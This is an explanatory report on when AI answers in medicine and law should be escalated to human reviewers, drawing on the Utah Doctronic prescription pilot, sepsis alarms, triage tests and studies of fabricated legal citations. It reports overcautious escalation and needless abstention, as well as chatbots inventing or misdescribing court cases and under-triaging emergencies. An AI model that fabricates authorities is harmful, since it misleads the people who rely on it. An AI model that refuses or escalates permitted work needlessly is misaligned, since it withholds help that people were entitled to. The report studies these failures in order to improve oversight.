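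Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they accumulate. Ancker and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. False alarms can thus make staff miss errors that the trigger has caught, an effect the simple cost rule leaves out. Suppose a trigger flags 80% of bad drafts but fires so often that staff read only half of its warnings. They will see 40% of the bad drafts. If a less sensitive trigger flagged only 70% but staff read 90% of its warnings, they would see 63%.

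The best-known failure of this kind is a sepsis alarm from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic's program estimated each patient's risk from data such as vital signs and laboratory results. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The results below are per 1,000 stays.

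| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 |

Epic's sepsis alarm had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Even the true alarms often added little, because doctors had already started treatment. The program flagged 6,971 hospital stays but caught only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, which is about 38 flagged stays for each of those patients. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold can reduce misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse, but it can't change the AUROC, which was only 0.63.

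Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Kamran and colleagues (2024) retested the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing, apparently because it had learned partly from what the doctors were already doing.

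Neither the drug alerts nor Epic's program was a language model, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how often a language model's trigger would be wrong. Clinicians' responses to frequent false alarms are more likely to apply to language models.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah has produced the most direct evidence on escalation by a medical chatbot. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, under a programme that suspends certain laws so that companies can test new technology. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how a patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the treatment, start a new one or handle controlled substances.

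The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes a system that must escalate a request to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a human. None of these triggers measures how rare the question is or how much text the model has seen about it.

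The pilot has three phases. In the first, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the system issues renewals and physicians review them soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. The first phase works as an experiment because physicians judge both the requests that the system would have released and those it escalated.

In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. If each request for more information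 counts as a miss, 1,000 requests divide as follows.

| | Physician needed | Renewal appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| System escalates | 193 | 87 |
| System renews | 65 | 655 |

Sensitivity is 75% (193 of 258) and specificity is 88% (655 of 742). About two in three escalations were needed, compared with one in eight alarms from Epic's sepsis model. This difference is partly because physicians thought about a quarter of requests needed their attention, whereas only 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis.

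Sensitivity depends on what counts as a miss. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If only the remaining 3% count as misses, there are 22 misses per 1,000 requests instead of 65, and sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity to 89%.

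This second count is biased in the system's favor because the second physician reviewed only the first one's objections, which could remove misses but not add any. A second review of the 655 renewals that the first physician approved might have found more misses. It would be fairer to have two physicians independently judge a random sample of all requests, with a third to settle disagreements.

The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the physician could agree on an unsafe renewal, and the case would count as a success.

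### Later figures and the state's review

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

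Newer figures fit poorly with the five-month results. Nonalgorithmic summarises data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published in October. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. That is far below the 72% that the system had recommended for renewal. The two percentages may have different denominators. For example, the 2,317 requests could include some that patients abandoned halfway or that were for drugs not on the list. If they don't include such requests, the system now calls a human much more often than it did in the first five months, and patients have lost most of the convenience.

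The state has begun its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. In 13 of the renewals examined, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If all 13 were among the renewals the AI had completed, they make up at least 2% of that group, close to the 3% without agreement in Doctronic's more generous count. The rate would be higher if the volunteers examined only some of the completed renewals. Doctronic still cites 97% agreement and no adverse events.

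Doctronic and the state also responded to the five-month results with different plans for the threshold. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians found many escalations overcautious. According to TechTarget, the state's data sheet describes overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome". The state has good reason not to hurry, given the earlier prices of $40 for a review and $2,000 for an error. Eliminating all 87 needless escalations per 1,000 requests would save $3,480, but two additional errors would cost $4,000.

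### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. They also objected that a refill is more than paperwork, because it is an occasion to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this assessment, they warned, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

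The state refused the next day. It said the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every decision. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that it could cancel the pilot at any time, and that the board was welcome to help review the data. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, later wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and physician oversight.

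The state's reply is convincing about the first phase, but it doesn't settle the argument about the third, when most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. If the system kept the same error rate and physicians sampled one renewal in ten, they would see only 6 or 7 of the 65 misses in every 1,000 requests. Five months without a reported injury also doesn't resolve the board's concern about outdated treatment, because that harm builds up slowly and patients may not connect it with a refill.

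However, the board's comparison with a careful doctor may overstate the care taken in ordinary practice. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) points out that clinicians covering for colleagues in busy practices often approve refills with little individual review. Utah pharmacists are already allowed to dispense one emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval. The fairest test would compare the AI's misses with those of existing refill services, but the office concedes that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review refills are limited.

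### Misses that no trigger can see

Much of the dispute concerns information that the system lacks. It checks requests against Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions patients have filled. The memorandum lists what a full health record could add, including kidney function, blood pressure, a new diagnosis, a recent pregnancy or a hospital note that a doctor has stopped the drug. A prescription can remain active in the dispensing data after a specialist has told the patient to stop taking the drug. The system then has no conflicting information, so the trigger does not fire. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," Jaiswal and colleagues write in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Nonalgorithmic quotes.

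The office considered requiring access to the patient's health record, or a free video appointment if no record was available. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic only to encourage patients to choose one of these and to document why they decline. It reasoned that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It also argued that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine lab monitoring.

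That second argument is weaker than it looks, because the list includes drugs that require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic names two of them, levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. The memorandum itself proposes laboratory checks for several drugs on the list. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the system would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a doctor. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions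 Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state eventually dropped two drugs.

These proposals set each drug's threshold according to how much harm a bad renewal could do. They don't measure whether the system is less reliable on uncommon drugs, and the pilot's design makes that hard to find out. According to Deseret News (2026), Doctronic must complete at least 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before it can leave the first phase. If a class had 250 renewals without an error, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.2%. But with 190 drugs in nine classes, each class has about 21 drugs on average, so 250 renewals would average about 12 per drug. Twelve renewals without an error would leave an upper bound of 22% on that drug's error rate, and the least common drugs would have fewer than 12.

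The company that sets the threshold also doesn't bear all the losses from a miss. Doctronic pays for the physician's time when its system escalates, but the patient suffers the harm when it fails to. The memorandum found that Doctronic's terms of service limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and it proposed that this limit should not apply to renewals. If a review costs $40 and the reviewer catches every error, a company that counted only a $200 loss would escalate requests with more than a 20% chance of error. If the patient's actual loss was $20,000, the right threshold would be 0.2%. Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance, and a serious injury could end the pilot, so it has more incentive to escalate than the $200 limit implies. The example is still a reason for a regulator to set, or at least approve, the threshold.

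### A chatbot that errs in both directions

A prescription service handles a narrow set of requests, but a general health chatbot must first work out how urgent a problem is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested this ability in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions from the public. The researchers wrote 60 patient cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's background and whether a relative played down the symptoms. They then compared the chatbot's advice with the urgency that doctors had assigned.

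ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. It also over-triaged many minor cases, recommending a doctor's appointment to people who could have looked after themselves at home. In borderline cases, its advice became less urgent when a relative played down the symptoms.

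OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people normally use the service, since they can add details over several messages and the chatbot can ask questions. That is a reasonable objection to treating 52% as the everyday error rate, but it applies less to someone who describes the symptoms once and acts on the first reply. A conversation also gives a worried relative more chances to play down the problem.

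Sending more cases to a human would not necessarily correct both errors, because they occur at different thresholds. The chatbot too often recommended a doctor's appointment when self-care was enough, and too often failed to recommend emergency care when it was needed. OpenAI could raise the threshold for recommending an appointment and lower the one for recommending emergency care, but this would work only if the model generally rated the true emergencies as more urgent than the other cases. A test of final recommendations can't show whether it did.

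A trigger that used data coverage to detect rarely documented questions would probably also have let the answer through, because diabetic ketoacidosis is a standard topic in medical textbooks. A fixed list of emergency symptoms would catch the condition only if it included the less obvious signs, such as vomiting and deep, rapid breathing in a person with diabetes. Each added symptom would also send more people with ordinary stomach bugs to hospital.

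### Warnings graded by severity

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tried to limit alert fatigue by interrupting clinicians only for the most serious warnings. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to check the clinician's notes during the visit. This reverses the roles in an oversight trigger, where a human reviews the model's work, but the problem of when to interrupt is the same. A green signal means the model found no problems. A yellow signal marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red signal marks a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician must read the warning before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision in every case.

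*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a random sample of visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Clinicians with the tool also left fewer red warnings unresolved, particularly after Penda began coaching them to use it.

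The study's results are encouraging for the design as a whole, but it had no group in which every warning interrupted the clinician. It can't show how much of the benefit came from the three colours and how much from the model's advice or the coaching. Staff of OpenAI and Penda carried out the study, and both organisations had an interest in its success. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. PATH, a global health organisation, has since undertaken a randomised trial to test whether the tool improves patients' health.

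Graded warnings also depend on how well the model judges severity. If a clinician prescribed lamotrigine for the patient with porphyria and the model linked the drug to no danger, the signal would be green. If the model only weakly associated the drug with the disease, the signal might be yellow, which a busy clinician could ignore. A clinic could treat certain combinations, such as porphyria with any new drug, as red regardless of the model's assessment. Because porphyria is rare, this rule would rarely interrupt anyone.

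### Which tasks can bear a low threshold

A language model can reasonably escalate medical answers that have only a small chance of error when a mistake could cause serious harm, few patients need the review, and waiting for it is safe. Renewals of drugs that reduce clotting are a good example, provided that patients ask before their pills run out. A needless review takes a few minutes, while a missed sign of bleeding could be fatal. If a patient has already run out, a short supply from the pharmacist can make the wait safer, but someone still has to weigh the risk of bleeding with the drug against the risk of a clot without it.

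The same reasoning applies to a planned change of anticonvulsant for a patient with porphyria. A hospital receives so few of these questions that it can escalate all of them, as long as each one reaches someone who knows the disease. But during a prolonged seizure, a trigger that queued the question until morning would do harm even if the specialist then answered it perfectly.

Low-risk treatments justify a higher threshold for calling a human. HealthDay describes another Utah pilot, in which an app made by Nolla Health prescribes eight topical acne medicines. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month. A sample that small would be a poor safeguard for flecainide, but it may be enough to reveal a recurring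 mistake with a skin cream before it harms many people.

A low threshold is rarely practical for tasks that generate warnings all day, even when the possible harm is severe. A sepsis alarm monitors every patient on a ward, so a small rise in its false alarm rate interrupts the same nurses much more often. Lowering the threshold of a model with an AUROC of 0.63 would mostly add to the warnings they already ignore. Such a hospital needs a more accurate risk score, or a second check that removes some false alarms before they reach the staff.

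## False alarms and misses in law

A lawyer usually has a few hours to check an answer, unlike a doctor treating a prolonged seizure. But legal errors can be just as final. If a chatbot tells a tenant that she has 14 days to answer an eviction claim and the court allows five, she can lose her home without a hearing. False alarms cost money. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour and spends 20 minutes confirming a correct citation adds $100 to the client's bill. If the chatbot refers a tenant to a lawyer she can't afford, she may get no answer at all.

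Courts can also penalise lawyers for false citations. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He kept filing false citations after the judge warned him, so she entered a default judgment, and his client lost without a decision on the merits. She later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Other penalties are much lighter. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. A law clerk had found false quotations in the lawyer's draft, but he asked the chatbot to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

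### Invented cases in court filings

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The first two counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the last comes from Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*

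| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 |

Part of this growth comes from older decisions that were added to the list late. In October 2026 the list held 939 cases from before 2026, about 250 more than it had held in mid-December 2025. Courts also overlook some fabrications. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a California dispute in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm repeated them in its own filings and in a draft order, which the judge signed.

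The list can't show how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured the rate directly in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). They gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight OpenAI models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The experiment included no models from 2026.

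Even when the fabrication rate per citation is low, the chance of at least one fabrication grows with the number of citations. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one fabrication at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. But errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures.

The newer models also wrote more citations per document and chose less famous cases. Other decisions had cited GPT-3.5's typical choice more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o's. It is harder for readers to tell whether an obscure case is real. But the choice of obscure cases can't fully explain the later rise in fabrication, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and some of these models had the lowest fabrication rate.

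### What a database lookup can settle

A US citation such as "*Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338" gives the case name, the volume, the series of published decisions and the first page, and sometimes the exact page that supports the point. Liu and colleagues identified five types of error in real filings. They planted examples in excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before language models were in common use, and also included case descriptions written by language models. GPT-5 then looked for the errors with access to legal databases and the web.

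| Error | What the checker needs | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A complete index of cases | Over 80% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | A complete index of cases | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | The opinion with official page numbers | 53% |
| The quotation is altered | The text of the opinion | 95% |
| The case doesn't support the point | The text and an understanding of it | 83% |

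Whether a case exists and matches its citation does not depend on the model's confidence. A program can look up every citation in a brief in seconds, so checking takes almost no effort and the cost rule gives a threshold close to zero. The same applies to quotations, which a program can compare word for word with the opinion. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York lawyer claimed to have checked her citations by hand. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge rejected her claim because such a check would have exposed the fake ones instantly, and he fined her $2,500.

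However, a lookup can fail to find a real citation if its database is incomplete. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs and could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, on CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. Most of the missing citations had reference numbers from Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases, which lawyers often use to cite unpublished decisions. Given the age of the briefs, nearly all of the missing citations were presumably real.

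If models cite such decisions as often as those lawyers did, a trigger that fired on every missing case would produce these results per 1,000 citations.

| Share of citations fabricated | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 66 | 95 | 59% |
| 1.23% (GPT-4o) | 12 | 101 | 89% |

Most of the false alarms would involve unpublished and local decisions, which are among the rarely documented sources that lawyers most need a reliable way to check. As models fabricated less, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

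Models differ in how often they make this mistake. The Princeton test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener didn't hold. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25%, confirmed 40 citations through other searches and left 33 unresolved. A checker should therefore report "not found" separately from "does not exist". Someone with access to a commercial database can then check the missing citations, although Liu and colleagues note that providers can charge up to $100 per query.

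Across the whole test, GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, so the share of correct flags would probably be lower in ordinary filings. The planted fabrications were also unusually easy to spot, because they named nonexistent series of published decisions.

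### Whether the case supports the point

A citation can pass every lookup and still misrepresent the case it cites. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases on Charlotin's list involve a real authority that does not support the claim. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents. Of the 3,609 individual errors analysed, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescribed cases and 20% were false quotations. The true share of misdescribed cases is probably higher, because a judge can discover an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim.

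Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether models can do that reading. They used 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The decisions supported some claims, contradicted others and did not address the rest. Seven models received the full decision with each claim, so they did not need to remember the case.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, classified 81%. All seven models were better at detecting claims that the decision contradicted than claims it did not address. They marked 1% to 9% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 4% to 49% of the unaddressed ones. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to extract the examples on which they modelled the claims.

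Some of the errors are debatable. One claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, while the decision gave only the number of the statute that defines this crime. Models that linked the statute number to the crime marked the claim as supported, which the benchmark counted as wrong. A lawyer might well accept the description. But filling gaps this way is dangerous when a model uses a rule from another state or an old version of a local ordinance.

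A case can also support the point but no longer be good law. A brief that relied on the *Chevron* doctrine after the Supreme Court overruled it could still cite a real case, quote it accurately and describe it correctly. CourtListener does not record whether later decisions have overruled a case. Commercial databases do, but someone still has to judge whether a later decision affects the point at issue and whether the ruling binds the local court.

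### When the right holding is missing

Most legal tests include the right answer among the options, but a search for legal authority may find nothing that fits. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the court attributed to that case. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 questions he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

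Six generative models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. He also tested four decision models, a new type of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They chose a wrong holding in 30% to 61%. The table shows the most cautious and least cautious model of each type.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
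|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 86% | 2% |
| Jev | Decision | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 61% | 10% |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices, but of the questions that had a right answer, it would needlessly send about one in four to a lawyer. Demir got a better balance by accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, and escalating the rest. Per 1,000 questions, this cut wrong citations from 184 to 94 but raised needless reviews from 30 to 127. The second model added only about 1% to the computing cost.

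By those figures, the second model is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review, which is very likely for a court filing. When Demir assumed that a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models escalated more than half of the questions. His scoring applies no penalty for a review when the right holding really is missing, so it understates the lawyer's total workload.

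The generative models were inexpensive and ran with little or no reasoning, so flagship models might do better. Demir also created the gaps artificially in 31% of the questions. In practice, the only authority may be from the wrong state, or a later court may have overruled it. A firm would need to measure how often such gaps occur in its own work before it could predict the number of false alarms.

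### Contradictory facts in a tax case

Sometimes the law is available but the client's facts conflict. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, gave six models the relevant US tax law and asked how much tax a person owed. The models could return a dollar amount or decline to answer. The researchers had inserted a contradiction in 108 versions of the cases. One version said that Alice and Bob filed both jointly and separately in 2017. GPT-5 mini still returned $6,621, the right answer to the original case.

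The researchers then asked the same model, in a separate call, whether the facts were complete and consistent. This time GPT-5 mini identified the conflict. They turned this check into a trigger that withholds the answer whenever the second call reports a contradiction.

| Model | Right on sound cases | Withheld on contradictions, without the check | With the check | Accuracy lost on sound cases |
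|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0 |

The extra call therefore raised the share of contradictory cases on which the models withheld an answer to between 71% and 83%, and lowered accuracy by at most 5.1 percentage points. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet answered without first reasoning through the calculation, which may explain their low accuracy. Claude Sonnet's accuracy did not fall, partly because it had already answered incorrectly on the sound cases that the check wrongly flagged.

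Even a low false alarm rate matters when contradictions are uncommon. GPT-5 mini wrongly reported a contradiction in 5.5% of sound cases. If 50 of 1,000 client files contained a contradiction, its check would catch about 39 of them and raise about 52 false alarms. Gemini raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 91 sound cases, so its true rate could still be about 3%.

Repeating the question was much less effective. For the four most accurate models, disagreement among three attempts revealed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. Most of the models ran with randomness turned off, though, which limited how much their answers could differ.

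The check works only for contradictions. On sound cases, the models reported missing facts 80% of the time, often because a strict reader could ask for details such as the taxpayer's age. A trigger that also fired on "missing" would send most cases to a lawyer. The researchers also gave the models the relevant law, so the check doesn't test whether a model knows an obscure rule. It could catch a tenant's conflicting statements about when her lease ends, but not a model's use of the wrong notice period.

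### Research tools that search legal databases

A 2024 test of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's assistant found error rates of 17% to 33%, although companies that sell legal research tools have long presented database search as the solution to invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites those rates as evidence that tools with database search hallucinate, but the products have changed since the test. Vals AI's July 2025 test used different questions and scoring, so comparing the two tests can't show how much the tools improved.

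Court records are more recent, but they don't provide an error rate. Demir cites *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 decision about filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The Straits Times reports that most people on Charlotin's list used general chatbots and that specialised tools appear more reliable. The list can't establish that difference in reliability without figures on how many people use each kind of tool. Specialised tools may also be listed less often because lawyers check their output more carefully.

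### A duty to check everything

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives US lawyers national guidance on generative AI. It lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract in a large set. But lawyers must review the tool's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors before submitting anything to a court.

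In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers in March 2026 for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that each had to pay $15,000, and that together they had to cover the other side's legal fees for the appeal and double its costs. The court emphasised that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing, whatever its source. It did not find that AI had produced the citations in this case. According to Demir, the State Bar of California and the Supreme Court of Texas have proposed rules against fabricated citations.

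Because of this duty, a trigger can't save a lawyer most of the time it could otherwise save on a court filing. Suppose a brief has 60 citations and each takes 10 minutes to check, for a total of 10 hours. A trigger that flagged 15 would save seven and a half hours if the lawyer could skip the other 45, but she has to check those too. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself.

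The trigger can still warn the lawyer about a doubtful case before she builds an argument on it, and catch mistakes she overlooks. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that their checker found more than ten errors in the older appellate briefs, including a reference to volume 216 that should have been 276. False alarms also add less work here, because the lawyer has to read the case anyway and only needs to look at it more closely. A firm can therefore set a low threshold for court filings.

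A trigger can save more time on work that does not go to court, such as sorting thousands of contracts or preparing an internal research note, where Opinion 512 leaves room for selective checking. Confidentiality may prevent a firm from sending such material to an outside service, so Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that a firm can run on its own computers, to imitate Jev. It was almost as accurate as Jev and chose a wrong holding about as often, but it needlessly abstained on 25% of the questions that had a right answer.

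### People without a lawyer

In LawDistrict's analysis, people representing themselves accounted for 60% of the US cases with AI errors. For them, a trigger that ends with "consult a lawyer" may only withhold the answer. The reviewer in the cost rule is then the person who asked the question. Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of giving a tenant the wrong court deadline, and she has a 60% chance of getting it wrong on her own. Withholding the answer would double her risk. The comparison changes if a refusal prompts her to call the court clerk, or if a confident wrong answer stops her from calling.

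Liu and colleagues suggest that companies build citation checks into their free models, and that a model unfit for legal work should abstain or pass important questions to a more capable one. Passing the question on is usually better for someone without a lawyer, because she still gets an answer. A tenants' service could also release the parts of an answer it has confirmed. It might show the current section of the county code with its date, say that it could not confirm whether weekends count, and give the number of the court's help desk, where the tenant could ask that one question.

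Free access to the law would also reduce the number of questions that need a lawyer. Liu and colleagues contrast the United States with Canada, where the non-profit database CanLII offers free court judgments from every jurisdiction, with generally complete coverage since 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple CanLII search is enough to confirm that a case exists. But CanLII bars automated agents from searching it, so people without a lawyer still have to check each citation by hand.

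## What the human reviewer adds

Like the tenant who has to find her own court deadline, a professional may know less about a flagged question than the model does. In law, a reviewer with enough time can often look up the answer. Any lawyer who can open the current county code can read the notice period there, even if she has never heard of the county. But published guidance on the porphyria question is contradictory, so a hospital needs a reviewer who has treated the disease.

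### Cases that are hard for both

Doctors and models tend to struggle with the same patients. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave seven models the admission records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases, after removing any stated diagnosis. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, included the right disease in its list of ten possible diagnoses for 70% of the patients. The admitting physicians were right, or on the right track, for 59%. Most of their other diagnoses only described the symptoms.

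The better the physicians had done on a patient, the higher the models tended to rank the right disease (a correlation of 0.65). Part of this link may come from the records, because a physician who suspects a disease asks about its typical signs and writes them down, which also makes the model's task easier. There were exceptions in both directions, including patients whom the physician diagnosed correctly but whose disease was missing from the model's list.

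This overlap weakens the case for escalation, because a reviewer's average error rate understates their error rate on flagged questions. Suppose a doctor errs on 5% of all questions but 35% of those the trigger flags. If a review costs 2% of the loss from an error, using the 35% rate instead of the 5% rate raises the cost rule's threshold from 7% to 37%.

### Learning to defer

A system can take this into account by estimating the human's accuracy on each question as well as its own, an approach called learning to defer. It extends the cost rule by giving each reviewer a separate error rate for each question. If p(x) is the chance that the draft answer to question x is wrong, rⱼ(x) is the chance that reviewer j gets it wrong, cⱼ is that reviewer's fee and L is the loss from an error, then escalating to reviewer j is worthwhile when

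p(x) > cⱼ/L + rⱼ(x)

The table applies this to three questions with invented error rates and a loss of $2,000 per error. Each cell gives the chance of error and the average total cost.

| Question | Release the draft | Generalist, $40 | Specialist, $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual metformin dose | 1%, $20 | 1%, $60 | 1%, $220 |
| Anticonvulsant in porphyria | 30%, $600 | 35%, $740 | 2%, $240 |
| County notice period | 40%, $800 | 3%, $100 | 2%, $240 |

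A trigger based only on the model's uncertainty might send the porphyria question to whichever doctor was on duty, which would be worse than releasing the draft. Learning to defer would send it to the specialist instead.

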